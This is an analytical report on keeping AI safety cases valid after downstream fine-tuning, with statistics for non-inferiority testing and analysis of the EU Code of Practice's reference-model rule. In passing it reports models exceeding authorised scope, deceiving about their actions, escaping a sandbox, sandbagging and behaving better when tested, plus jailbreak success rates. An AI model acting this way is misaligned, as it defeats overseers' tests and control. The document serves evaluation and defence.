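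In a reliability argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but claims that it won't, assuming that it behaves in use as it did in tests. OpenAI's experience shows how little further training it can take to make that assumption false. In September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the scope that users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was also more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi. Anyone who had assumed that the predecessor's results would carry over would have been wrong. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra. A downstream developer who trains a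 model to be persistent could easily cause the same problem.

Longer tasks can also make earlier evidence inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model trained for long-running tasks encountered failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Scaffolding that turns a chatbot into an agent working for hours lengthens tasks in a similar way, so tests based on short conversations would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

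The last kind of argument depends on restricting the model's users, tools and connections, and on those limits holding against this particular model. Giving the model a new internet connection clearly invalidates the argument. Improving its hacking skill can also do so, though less visibly, because the original developer tested the barriers against a weaker model. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for hacking would need to repeat such a test with the modified version.

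### Tracing a change through the argument

Safety engineers have long had to update safety cases when systems change. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, drew on published literature and discussions with engineers at Rolls-Royce to find out why these updates go wrong. Some changes look harmless but turn out to be significant. Indirect effects are hard to follow through a long written document, and many of the assumptions aren't written down.

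Their remedy is to draw the safety case as a tree, with explicit links between claims, evidence and context, and to trace each change along the links. They call the first part of the work the damage phase and the second the recovery phase. For a modified AI model, the procedure could look like this:

1. List everything the case takes for granted, including the exact weights, the tools, the users, the safeguards and the conditions under which the original developer ran its tests.
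2. Mark each item that the modification touches.
3. Follow the links from the marked items to the claims that depend on them. Damaged evidence threatens the claims above it. A damaged assumption or context also threatens every claim below the point where it enters the argument, because smaller claims inherit the context of larger ones.
4. Decide for each threatened claim whether the old evidence still supports it, whether new evidence could, or whether the claim is now false.
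5. Repair the argument from the top down, and trace the repair in the same way as the original change, since it can damage something else.
6. Record every decision and the reason for it, including decisions that a change has no effect.

The tracing in step 3 deliberately includes everything the change might affect, and an engineer then rules out the items it doesn't. Kelly and McDermid want the engineer to write down the reasons for these "no-impact" decisions, because a mistaken one could hide the full consequences of the change.

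One of their examples is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which must respond in under 5 seconds. Analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in timing tests was 2.4 seconds. Someone later finds a flaw in the tool that analysed the code. This casts doubt on the 2.7-second claim, and therefore on whether the system meets the 5-second requirement. But the timing tests are still evidence that it does, since the slowest response was 2.6 seconds under the limit. The engineers could accept the weaker argument for now, but it would probably be better to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, they would have to change the 2.7-second claim but not the 5-second requirement.

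The reactor's case withstood the flaw because it had a safety margin and two independent kinds of evidence. An original developer can build both into an AI safety case. For example, the developer could show that the model scores far below the limit on a biology test and that its training data contained no detailed instructions for making pathogens.

This method is harder to apply to neural networks than to reactors. An engineer who replaces a valve can often show that the wiring is unaffected, but full fine-tuning can change every weight, and no one can identify the weights that matter only for biology. Any measurement of the original model may therefore no longer hold for the modified one. Even for conventional systems, *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review, found that existing methods tend to mark too many parts of a case as affected. In industry, engineers were still updating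 cases by hand, which was expensive and led to errors. Jaradat and Bate explain in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* that such caution is still reasonable because the parts of a case depend on one another so heavily that a seemingly minor change may have a major effect.

A downstream developer can still reuse much of the original safety case. Changing the weights doesn't affect the analysis of what an attacker would need, the choice of tests, the reasons for the limits or the records of the original training data. Reusing these mostly saves the developer the expert work of designing the argument, but the developer still has to repeat the measurements. If the developer adds scaffolding, it has to measure the whole system with its tools attached.

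### The security firm's claims

Suppose that the original developer of the security firm's model made the following safety case, with invented figures:

- **Top claim:** with its weights public, the model does not pose unacceptable risk.
  - **Hacking:** the model can't give serious help with attacks on software. It solved 12% of a set of expert problems, and the limit is 40%.
  - **Biological weapons:** the model can't give serious help with making them. It scored 20% on a laboratory test, where the limit is 50%, and the developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data.
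  - **Refusals:** the model refuses other harmful requests. It refused 96% of a set of 1,000.
  - **Conduct:** the model keeps to its instructions when it uses tools. It did so in 500 short tasks.

The hacking claim assumes that nobody will train the model specifically for hacking. This is a poor assumption about an open-weight model, and a careful developer would have tried such training before release and tested the result. If the original developer had done this and the score had stayed below 40%, the firm would have much less to prove.

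The firm's fine-tuning, its looser rules on malicious code and its test machine each affect parts of this case. Its analysis might produce these results:

| Claim | What the modification touches | What carries over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Assumption about special training; weights; tools | Test problems and limit | False: the score is now 55% |
| Biological weapons | Weights | Test questions, limit and records of the original training data | Survives: a fresh test gives 21% |
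| Refusals | Weights; rules on malicious code | Test requests, with the old score as a baseline | Open until the firm has repeated the test |
| Conduct | Weights; tools | Very little, because the old tasks used simpler tools | Open until the firm has tested the model with its own tools |

No additional test can support the hacking claim, because the firm set out to make it false. The firm could argue that 55% is also safe, but it would have to challenge the original developer's reasons for choosing 40%.

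The biological-weapons claim is more likely to hold. The firm's data contains no biology, which the firm can check by searching the dataset, and the records of what the original developer removed are still accurate. But fine-tuning might have improved the model's general ability to solve problems or made it readier to answer questions it used to avoid, so the old score isn't enough by itself. A new score of 21% is far enough below the limit that the claim would hold even with a fairly large measurement error. How close two scores must be to count as equivalent is a statistical question, and it matters much more when the margin is small.

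The firm should report refusal scores separately for each category and state in advance where it expects a change. It wants the model to answer some questions about malicious code, so it expects a lower score in that category, but a lower score on fraud or poisoning would be an unintended side effect. An average across categories would hide the difference.

Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code can cause broad misbehaviour, so the conduct claim needs attention. The firm's data openly identifies the flaws, which probably makes this less likely, but the firm still has to test the model on unrelated questions and on long tasks with the new machine.

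With the hacking claim gone, the top claim fails too. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the firm can relax the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The firm can't relax the requirement if a regulator decides what risk is acceptable, and more evidence won't restore the hacking claim. But the firm can restrict the context. The new top claim would be that the modified model poses no unacceptable risk when 40 analysts use it on a closed network. A claim about how well the model is confined would replace the hacking claim.

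The firm therefore can't show that the original case is materially unchanged, and has to mitigate the added risk instead. Its analysis still lets it reuse the biological-weapons argument and perhaps the other two. The 55% score also matters for the new claim, because the closed network has to contain a model much better at hacking than the original.

The firm should finish all its repairs before it runs the final tests, and it should run those tests on the version it intends to use. If it finds that the model's refusals of fraud requests have weakened and adjusts the weights to repair them, it has modified the model again, and its new biology score comes from a version it no longer uses.

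A useful record would give the hash of that version and, for each claim, any assumption affected, the decision, the evidence and the name of the person responsible. The entry for an unaffected claim can be short, for example, "The analysis of what a biological attacker needs is unchanged because it does not depend on the model."

### Gaps in the original case

The firm's analysis assumes an unusually tidy original case. In practice, some of the information a downstream developer needs may exist only in a confidential version of the case, and the original developer may never have written down the rest.

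Kelly and McDermid give an example of an unwritten assumption in a safety argument. On British trains, a buzzer warns the driver of danger, and the argument assumes that drivers pay attention to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it automatically, and the argument fails even though the equipment still works. Monitoring of AI models has the same weakness. A safety case might say that staff review every conversation that a filter flags. If a modified model is used mostly to work with malicious code, the filter might flag thousands of legitimate conversations, and staff might start dismissing the alerts without reading them.

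Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that an assumption that is valid in one context may be invalid in another, and that the effects of a change may not be obvious. For example, an original developer that tested refusals only in English might not have thought to mention the language. A company that fine-tunes the model for customers in Indonesia would then be relying on an assumption that the safety case doesn't state.

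The safest response to a gap in the original safety case is to treat the missing assumption as one that the modification has broken. If the case doesn't state which tools the original developer used in a hacking test, the downstream developer has to assume that its own tools make a difference and test again. A careless original case therefore makes more work for everyone who modifies the model, and with enough gaps, writing a new case takes less work than reusing the old one. Regulators would have to expect this, because the safety-case duty is lighter than writing a full safety case only if the original is good enough to reuse.

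Evidence can depend on other evidence in ways that a claim tree doesn't show, which Kelly and McDermid acknowledge as a limit of their method. In AI testing, the most common example is probably the automated judge. A developer might use one classifier to score refusals, biology answers and conduct, after checking its accuracy on the original model's responses. Fine-tuning can change the style of those responses and cause the judge to misclassify them, as happened with Llama Guard in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The error would then affect all three claims. The downstream developer should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions on the modified model.

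Feakins and colleagues object more fundamentally that too many current AI safety cases are arguments developers make after training that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers do test for bird strikes, but they also argue from the design decisions they made throughout development. If this criticism is right, downstream developers have a problem, because modifying a model makes most of the evidence in a case built on test scores obsolete. Evidence about the training data lasts longer. But training decisions don't determine a model's behaviour as predictably as an engine's design determines its strength, so an AI safety case will probably always need many measurements.

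The same paper also objects to dividing a safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, because the stages of development affect one another. A downstream developer that reuses another organisation's case is making this kind of division. Tracing the links between the parts partly answers the objection, if the original developer recorded those links.

### Keeping a case up to date

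Many downstream developers modify their models repeatedly, and a safety case can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Buhl and colleagues describe a good case as a living document. The developer chooses measurements that show whether the case's claims are still true and keeps tracking them after deployment. For instance, if the case gives a success rate for refusals, the developer compares it with the rate in actual use. The developer updates the case at regular intervals or after specific events, such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards or a significant improvement to the system.

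A company that retrains its model every week could automate part of this. It would run the same tests on each new version, compare the scores with the limits in the safety case, and stop the release if any score exceeded its limit. This works for numerical claims. To detect that someone had connected the model to the company's email, the automated check would also have to compare the model's current tools with those listed in the safety case.

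Software can trace the possible effects of such a change, and Kelly and McDermid found such software vital for all but trivially simple safety cases. With their tool, an engineer still decides which effects are real. A fully automatic update of the safety case would either miss changes in context or require new tests for almost everything.

Corrections to a safety case also have to reach the developers who relied on it. If the original developer discovers that its biology test contained wrong answers, every downstream safety case that reused the test has the same fault, much as the flawed analysis tool undermined the reactor's timing claim. An authority could use the register of modifications to find those developers.

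### Several developers in turn

A safety margin can disappear through a series of small modifications, just as refusals can. Suppose three developers work in succession on a model that solved 12% of the hacking problems, and each raises the score by 10 percentage points, to 22%, 32% and then 42%. Each developer could honestly describe its change as modest, but the third change takes the model past the 40% limit. Each should compare its result with the limit in the original safety case and tell the next developer how much of the margin remains. The third developer would then know that it had only eight points left.

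Two modifications that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. One developer might give the model tools for running code and scanning networks, and correctly conclude that it lacks the skill to do much damage with them. A second might start from another copy of the same model, improve its hacking skill, and correctly conclude that it can do little without tools. A third developer who combines their work can't rely on these conclusions, because each depended on something that the other modification changed. The third developer has to treat both modifications as one and trace their combined effects through the original safety case.

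Restrictions can also be lost when a model passes from one developer to another. If the security firm gave its weights to a partner, the safety case would still depend on restricting use to 40 named analysts and a closed network, but those restrictions would not transfer with the weights. The partner would have to set up equivalent restrictions or make a different safety argument.

Later developers rely on earlier developers' decisions that a modification had no impact, so they need to know the reasons for those decisions. If a developer in the middle of the chain kept no records, the next one should go back to the last version with a documented case and treat everything since then as a single modification. It may then have to test the effects of changes that it didn't make and knows little about.

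Longer chains also need more people who can do the analysis. Williams and colleagues warn that if many more organisations have to produce safety cases, there may not be enough qualified experts, and regulators may have less time to examine each case. A hurried reviewer could easily check the latest modification but miss a mistaken no-impact decision made three developers earlier.

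## How to show that a modified model is as safe as the original

The security firm's model scored 21% on the biology test, and the original scored 20%. Whether that counts as "unchanged" depends on what the firm wants to show and on how many questions the test had.

### Three meanings of "materially unchanged"

A developer who claims that a modification changed nothing material could mean any of these:

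- The model behaves as it did before.
- Its measured risk has not risen by more than a set margin.
- The conclusion of the safety case still holds, even if the model behaves differently.

The answers often differ. In the table below, the first row uses results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and the other rows are invented.

| Modification | Same behaviour? | Risk within the margin? | Conclusion still holds? |
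|---|---|---|---|
| Training on science questions raises Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29.5% to 75.3% and cuts its harmful responses from 27.0% to 14.2% | No | Yes, for harmful responses | For refusals, yes; the new scientific skill needs its own check |
| Training raises a biology score from 20% to 30%, with a margin of 2 points and a limit of 50% | No | No | Yes |
| Training raises a hacking score from 39.5% to 40.5%, with a margin of 2 points and a limit of 40% | Nearly | Yes | No |
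| Quantization lets a model run on a laptop, and the safety case assumed that only data centres could run it | Nearly | Yes | No |

The safety-case duty concerns whether the conclusion of the original safety case still holds for the modified model. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer might satisfy a general safety principle by keeping the modified model "within the bounds of the safety case" that the original developer produced. Evidence about behaviour or relative risk can help support the conclusion. For example, if the modification raised the model's risk by at most two points and the original was ten points below the limit, the conclusion still holds.

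Some definitions of change ignore whether the model got better or worse. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a change in a measured behaviour that exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the measure and the application. In their invented example, a medical assistant correctly tells users to call for urgent help 85% of the time. Fine-tuning raises this to 90%, and a later change to its prompts lowers it to 20%. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the drop counts as a shift. But a rise from 85% to 97% would also count, even though nobody would want to stop a developer from making that improvement.

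### Measuring how differently two models behave

In a study commissioned by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined how to measure such changes. They wanted to help decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one under the AI Act. That is a different question from whether the model is safe, but a regulator that required "the same behaviour" would need the same measurements.

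Their preferred method compares capability profiles. A profile gives the model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult a task it can manage. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

distance = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o is the original model's level in a domain and m is the modified model's. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer summing the four differences to using only the largest, because distances measured this way add up over successive modifications, provided the modifications push each capability in the same direction. If two developers in turn each raise the same capability by half a level, the total distance from the original is one level. This would help a regulator worried about many small changes.

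The method has two serious drawbacks for safety purposes. A model that loses a level is as distant from the original as one that gains a level. The profile is also meant to detect broad changes and disregard improvements at only a few specific tasks. The security firm made that kind of change, so its model could be much better at hacking and still have almost the same profile.

The other method compares the two models' answers to individual questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Goel and colleagues designed it to study what happens when AI models grade or train other models, and found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The formula is:

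CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, a model assigns a probability to each option. The observed agreement on one question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. It equals the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over all the options. The overall figure is the average across all questions.

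Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the two models assign to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. The first product covers agreement on right answers, and the rest covers agreement on the same wrong answer. Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the correction matters.

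Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right and are always completely certain of their answers. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they give the same answer to 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the models agree only as much as unrelated ones would, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

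A regulator would have trouble setting a fixed threshold on this scale, because a model may not score 1 even against an exact copy of itself. If a model gives 80% to the correct option of every four-option question and divides the other 20% equally, its observed agreement with the copy is 0.64 + 3 × (0.2/3)², or 0.653. That equals the agreement expected by chance, so CAPA is 0. Real models vary in their confidence and would score higher, but an untouched copy would still usually score below 1. The regulator could instead measure the original against itself and judge the modified model by the drop from that score. It could also use the simpler version of CAPA, which counts only the option each model chooses. Identical copies always score 1 on that version, but Goel and colleagues found it less informative.

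CAPA also depends heavily on which questions the developer uses. This can be useful, since a developer can choose questions about hacking to look for a change in hacking. But the measure was built for multiple-choice tests, and according to Pacchiardi and colleagues, nobody had tested its extension to other formats. Most of the evidence a safety case needs about refusals or long agent tasks isn't multiple-choice. Like the profile distance, CAPA also doesn't show whether a change is for better or worse, so Qwen3-4B, which became far more accurate and less harmful, would probably have a low score.

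### Using compute or data as a proxy

Testing every modified model in this way would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that a developer can measure from the training process. They list money spent, computation used, the amount and variety of data, and measures of "strength", such as how many bits per weight remain after quantization.

A proxy is useful only if it predicts the change in behaviour, which researchers have to establish by experiment. One proposal is to take one method at a time, such as fine-tuning with adapters, apply it in varying amounts to several models, and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. If the amount predicted the change well enough, a regulator could convert a threshold for behaviour into one for computation or data. It would have to do this separately for each popular method, because some methods need less computation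 or data than others to change a model by the same amount. The direction of the change also matters, since removing a skill is much easier than adding one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no thresholds, for behaviour or for the proxies, because they consider this a policy choice. They also discuss the more ambitious idea of proving before release that a given amount of fine-tuning can't change behaviour by more than a certain amount. Such a bound would be very useful. An original developer could promise that its safety case covered all fine-tuning on fewer than, say, a million tokens, and small developers would not have to prove anything themselves. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that provides such a bound and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. The experiment in which refusals collapsed after 100 harmless examples suggests that a valid bound could cover only an extremely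 small amount of fine-tuning. The EU's one-third rule still uses computation as an indication, without this kind of experimental support.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already lets providers rely on one model's assessment for another. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published in July 2025. Following it is voluntary. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, although it states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

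The final text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with a "safe reference model". A model can have this status for a particular systemic risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
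2. The provider relying on it has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

Another model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if:

1. The provider has looked for new ways in which the risk could materialise and foresees none that are materially different.
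2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk. The provider may disregard a "negligible margin of error" and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no other difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

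The provider must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

In return, the provider doesn't have to hire independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It still has to submit an initial report explaining how the model meets the conditions.

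This rule combines all three meanings of "materially unchanged". The benchmark condition compares measured capability, while the others cover behaviour and the reasons for thinking the model safe. The benchmark condition is sensibly one-sided, because a model with lower scores meets it no matter how much its answers differ. But a weaker model that had lost some of its safeguards could still fail the last condition.

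The option to use an older model is harder to defend. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no one has assessed it under the code, as long as there is no particular reason to think it dangerous. Newer reference models need a full assessment, which seems to prevent a chain in which each model relies on the previous one. If a developer skips part of the assessment because its model resembles another, that model hasn't been fully assessed, so the next developer would have to use one that has.

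### Whether a downstream developer could use the rule

The drafters seem to have had a single company's models in mind. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

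The text does not limit the rule to a provider's own models, but the visibility condition makes it harder to apply to other models. The code assumes that a provider has enough visibility into models it developed itself and into any model for which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, interprets this as access to weights and training details.

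A developer that downloads an open-weight model often lacks the training details, and a customer that fine-tunes a model through an API normally lacks both those details and the weights. Each could still argue that its visibility was "sufficient", because the text only describes when visibility can be assumed, and it requires a safety margin for missing information, which implies that some may be missing. But the margin has to widen as the developer knows less, and a developer who knew very little might need one so wide that no real modification would pass.

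A downstream developer may also be unable to tell whether a newer model has reference status, because the reports go to the AI Office and only summaries become public. An original developer that never signed the code may not have written such a report. Campos said in August 2025 that Meta, whose Llama models many downstream developers use, had not signed. The condition is therefore easiest to meet for models released before July 2025, since release dates are public.

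The rule wouldn't apply to the security firm, because the firm did far too little fine-tuning to count as a provider. But the rule would give a reasonable result if it were used as a template for the safety-case duty. The hacking score of the firm's model rose from 12% to 55%, so the model would clearly fail for cyberattacks. It might pass for biological weapons, depending on what "negligible" means.

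The template could miss a loss of refusals. Its required benchmarks measure capabilities, so a loss of refusals would count only as a "known" difference or as other grounds for concern, and a developer that never tested its model's refusals would know of no difference. Original developers usually test refusals anyway and have other duties under the code that cover safeguards, but a rule for downstream developers would have to require the test explicitly.

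### Why finding no difference proves little

Finding no statistically significant difference between two models does not show that they are equally safe. Suppose a developer sends 100 harmful requests to the original model and another 100 to the modified one. The original complies with one and the modified model with four. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so the developer reports that fine-tuning had no significant effect on safety. But these results are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in the compliance rate to an increase of about seven percentage points.

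A significance test assumes that the models are equally safe unless there is strong evidence against it. The fewer prompts a developer tests, the less likely it is to find such evidence, so a legal duty based on this test would give developers an incentive to test less.

Developers often claim that a quantized or otherwise compressed model is equivalent to its original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 such claims from papers, model pages and software documentation. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with the individual answers that an outsider would need to check the claim.

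Similar averages can also hide a lot of change. Singh compared public results for 1,707 combinations of a compressed model and a task. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those 145 it got different questions right. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.58 points on school mathematics, although 9.1% of the questions were answered correctly only by one version and 8.5% only by the other. Similarly, a modified model could start helping with poisons and stop helping with fraud while its average refusal rate stayed the same. Whether the safety case still held would depend on which requests the model had started and stopped refusing.

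A very large test creates the opposite problem, because it can detect differences too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even negligible effects statistically significant. In *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, four of the 12 models had a detectable gap between the languages, but every gap was at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin the researchers had allowed.

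### Non-inferiority tests

In a non-inferiority test, the developer instead starts by assuming that the modified model is unacceptably worse than the original, and has to produce enough evidence to reject this. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the procedure for prediction models. Before testing, someone chooses a margin below which a loss would be tolerable in practice. Medicine regulators use equivalence limits similarly when they compare drugs.

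For refusals, the developer calculates the largest increase in the failure rate that is still compatible with the results:

largest plausible increase = (rate after − rate before) + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the developer repeated the test with new prompts. The model passes if the largest plausible increase is smaller than the margin. The factor 1.645 sets the one-sided error at 5%, so a model whose true increase equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

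The developer also wants a good chance of passing if the modification did no harm. This chance is called the power of the test, and 80% is a common target. Singh gives a formula for planning equivalence tests, which for independent prompts is:

prompts per model = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, and p is the true failure rate, assumed to be the same for both models. If the original fails on 1% of prompts and the margin is one percentage point, the result is 6.18 × 0.0198 / 0.0001, or about 1,220 prompts for each model. The original should then fail about 12 times. If it fails exactly 12 times, the modified model passes with at most 15 failures.

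A one-point margin sounds strict, but here it would tolerate almost a doubling of the failure rate, from 1% to nearly 2%. Stricter margins are expensive, because halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts:

| Failure rate of the original | Margin | Independent prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 790 |
| 5% | 1 point | 5,900 |
| 1% | 1 point | 1,220 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 4,900 |
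| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 12,400 |

These figures assume that the modification left the true failure rate unchanged. If it raised the rate from 1% to 1.5%, the developer would need about 6,100 prompts per model for the same chance of showing that the increase is less than one percentage point. A developer who expects a small increase should therefore plan a much larger test.

Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. The rate at which the two models disagree then replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. If they disagree on 1% of prompts, about 620 prompts are enough for a one-point margin. In Singh's collection of compressed models, this pairing typically cut the number to about a quarter. Fine-tuned models probably disagree with their originals more often than compressed ones do, so pairing may reduce the number less for them.

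Both models should also be tested at the same time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a bias audit of the same dated version of GPT-4.1 exactly a year later, using nine measures that covered matters such as sex, ethnic origin and elite education. Five of the nine were equivalent to the year before within a loose margin, but none were within a margin half as wide, though for some measures the test was too small to show equivalence. A developer that compares its new results with the original developer's year-old published scores therefore can't be sure that its own modification caused the difference, even if the version name is the same.

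The regulator or the original safety case should set the margin in advance, because a developer choosing its own after seeing the results would be tempted to pick a generous one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that its data would support. A downstream developer could do the same and report, for example, that refusals of fraud requests fell by at most 0.8 points. The regulator could then decide whether that was acceptable.

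### Testing against a limit instead

If the original safety case contains a limit, the developer can often show that the modified model is below it instead of showing that the model is close to the original. This may take far less evidence.

Suppose the security firm's biology test had 200 questions. With so few questions, the scores of 20% and 21% are consistent with a true increase of up to nearly eight points. To rule out an increase of more than two points, the firm would need almost 5,000 independent questions per model, and few expert-written tests are that long. But 200 questions are enough to show that its model is comfortably below the safety case's limit of 50%, because the largest plausible true score for a model that scored 21% is about 26%.

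The firm has to compare the modified model with the original if its claim is close to the limit, or if the claim has no limit and only a past refusal rate. In this example, the original refused 96% of 1,000 harmful requests. If the firm gives both models the same requests, it can meet a two-point margin as long as the models disagree on no more than about 6% of them. A thousand requests would probably be too few for a one-point margin.

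### Similar prompts and many tests

All of this arithmetic assumes independent prompts. Real test sets often contain many variations of one idea, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. Suppose that a developer writes 122 scenarios and rewords each of them ten times. It has 1,220 prompts, but they contain less information than 1,220 separate ones. Statisticians correct for this with a factor:

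1 + (prompts per scenario − 1) × correlation

If the correlation between versions of the same scenario is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the 1,220 prompts provide about as much information as 222 independent ones. Asking the same question many times has a similar effect. Developers can address this by writing more scenarios and calculating the standard error from differences between scenarios instead of between prompts. *Beyond Point Estimates* applies this calculation to clustered data in general.

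A developer that must pass a separate test for each of ten risks doesn't need a stricter error limit for each test, because a model that is unacceptably worse on even one risk still has only about a 5% chance of passing the test for that risk. But a harmless modification could easily fail at least one test. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 2,650 prompts for each risk instead of 1,220. Averaging the ten results would require fewer prompts but could hide a decline on a single risk.

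Fine-tuning usually produces many versions of a model, and if a developer keeps testing them until one passes, that version may have passed by chance. If 20 versions are all worse than the original by the full margin, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should use one set of prompts to choose the version and a fresh set, preferably one the developer has never seen, for the final test.

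### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

A capability test measures only the abilities that the tester manages to draw out of the model. If this process, called elicitation, is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless. The EU's code requires providers to put at least as much effort and skill into elicitation as the relevant attackers would, using better prompts, tools, more computing time and further fine-tuning. It also requires them to test the model with the kind of software that people will use with it.

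Testing the original and modified models with the same weak elicitation tends to hide differences between them. If the test software crashes whenever a model tries to run code, two models with very different hacking skills may both score 5%, and the modified one will easily pass a non-inferiority test. Larger samples don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

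Scoring can distort test results as much as elicitation can. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, one model's measured accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A rule that works for the original model may extract answers incorrectly from a fine-tuned version's text.

A developer can guard against both problems by also testing a model that should fail. This could be a copy of the original with deliberately weakened refusals for a refusal test, or one with extra training in hacking for a hacking test. If the test can't distinguish that copy from the original, a good result for the real modification means very little. The developer would have to keep the copy secure and delete it afterwards.

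Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The code treats deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as a form of deception that testers must try to minimise. METR's template includes a scenario in which a model refuses harmful requests whenever it detects an evaluation and complies otherwise. Comparing two models does not protect against this either, because fine-tuning might make a model better at detecting tests. Its refusal rate would then improve in the test while its behaviour in use stayed the same or got worse.

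Testers can check a model's written reasoning, if it has any, for signs that it recognizes a test, and report how often these occur in each version. They can also build tests from real requests, with private details removed, or compare test results with a sample of actual use. A downstream developer may be well placed to do this because it knows its users' requests better than the original developer does. But if a model has few users, most real requests will be harmless and won't show how it would respond to a dangerous one.

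### Rare and severe failures

A model that passes every test can still be less safe than its score suggests. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest plausible failure rate, roughly 3/n. A model that passes all of 300 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. If the original also passed all 300, its true failure rate might be 1 in 10,000, and the modification could have made failures a hundred times more common without changing the test results.

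To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. An automated judge can score that many short answers, but it would probably make errors far more often than the model failed. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a model that receives a million dangerous requests a year would still comply with 100 of them. That hardly matters if the failures are rude answers, but even one could be too many if it gives working instructions for making a pathogen.

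Random prompts also poorly imitate an attacker, who keeps trying until something works. Automated attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the medical version of Llama 2 that refused all 100 plainly worded requests. Some failures depend on a particular phrase or situation that a random sample is unlikely to contain. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that the possible inputs to a language model are practically unlimited, so a finite benchmark can expose symptoms but not their causes.

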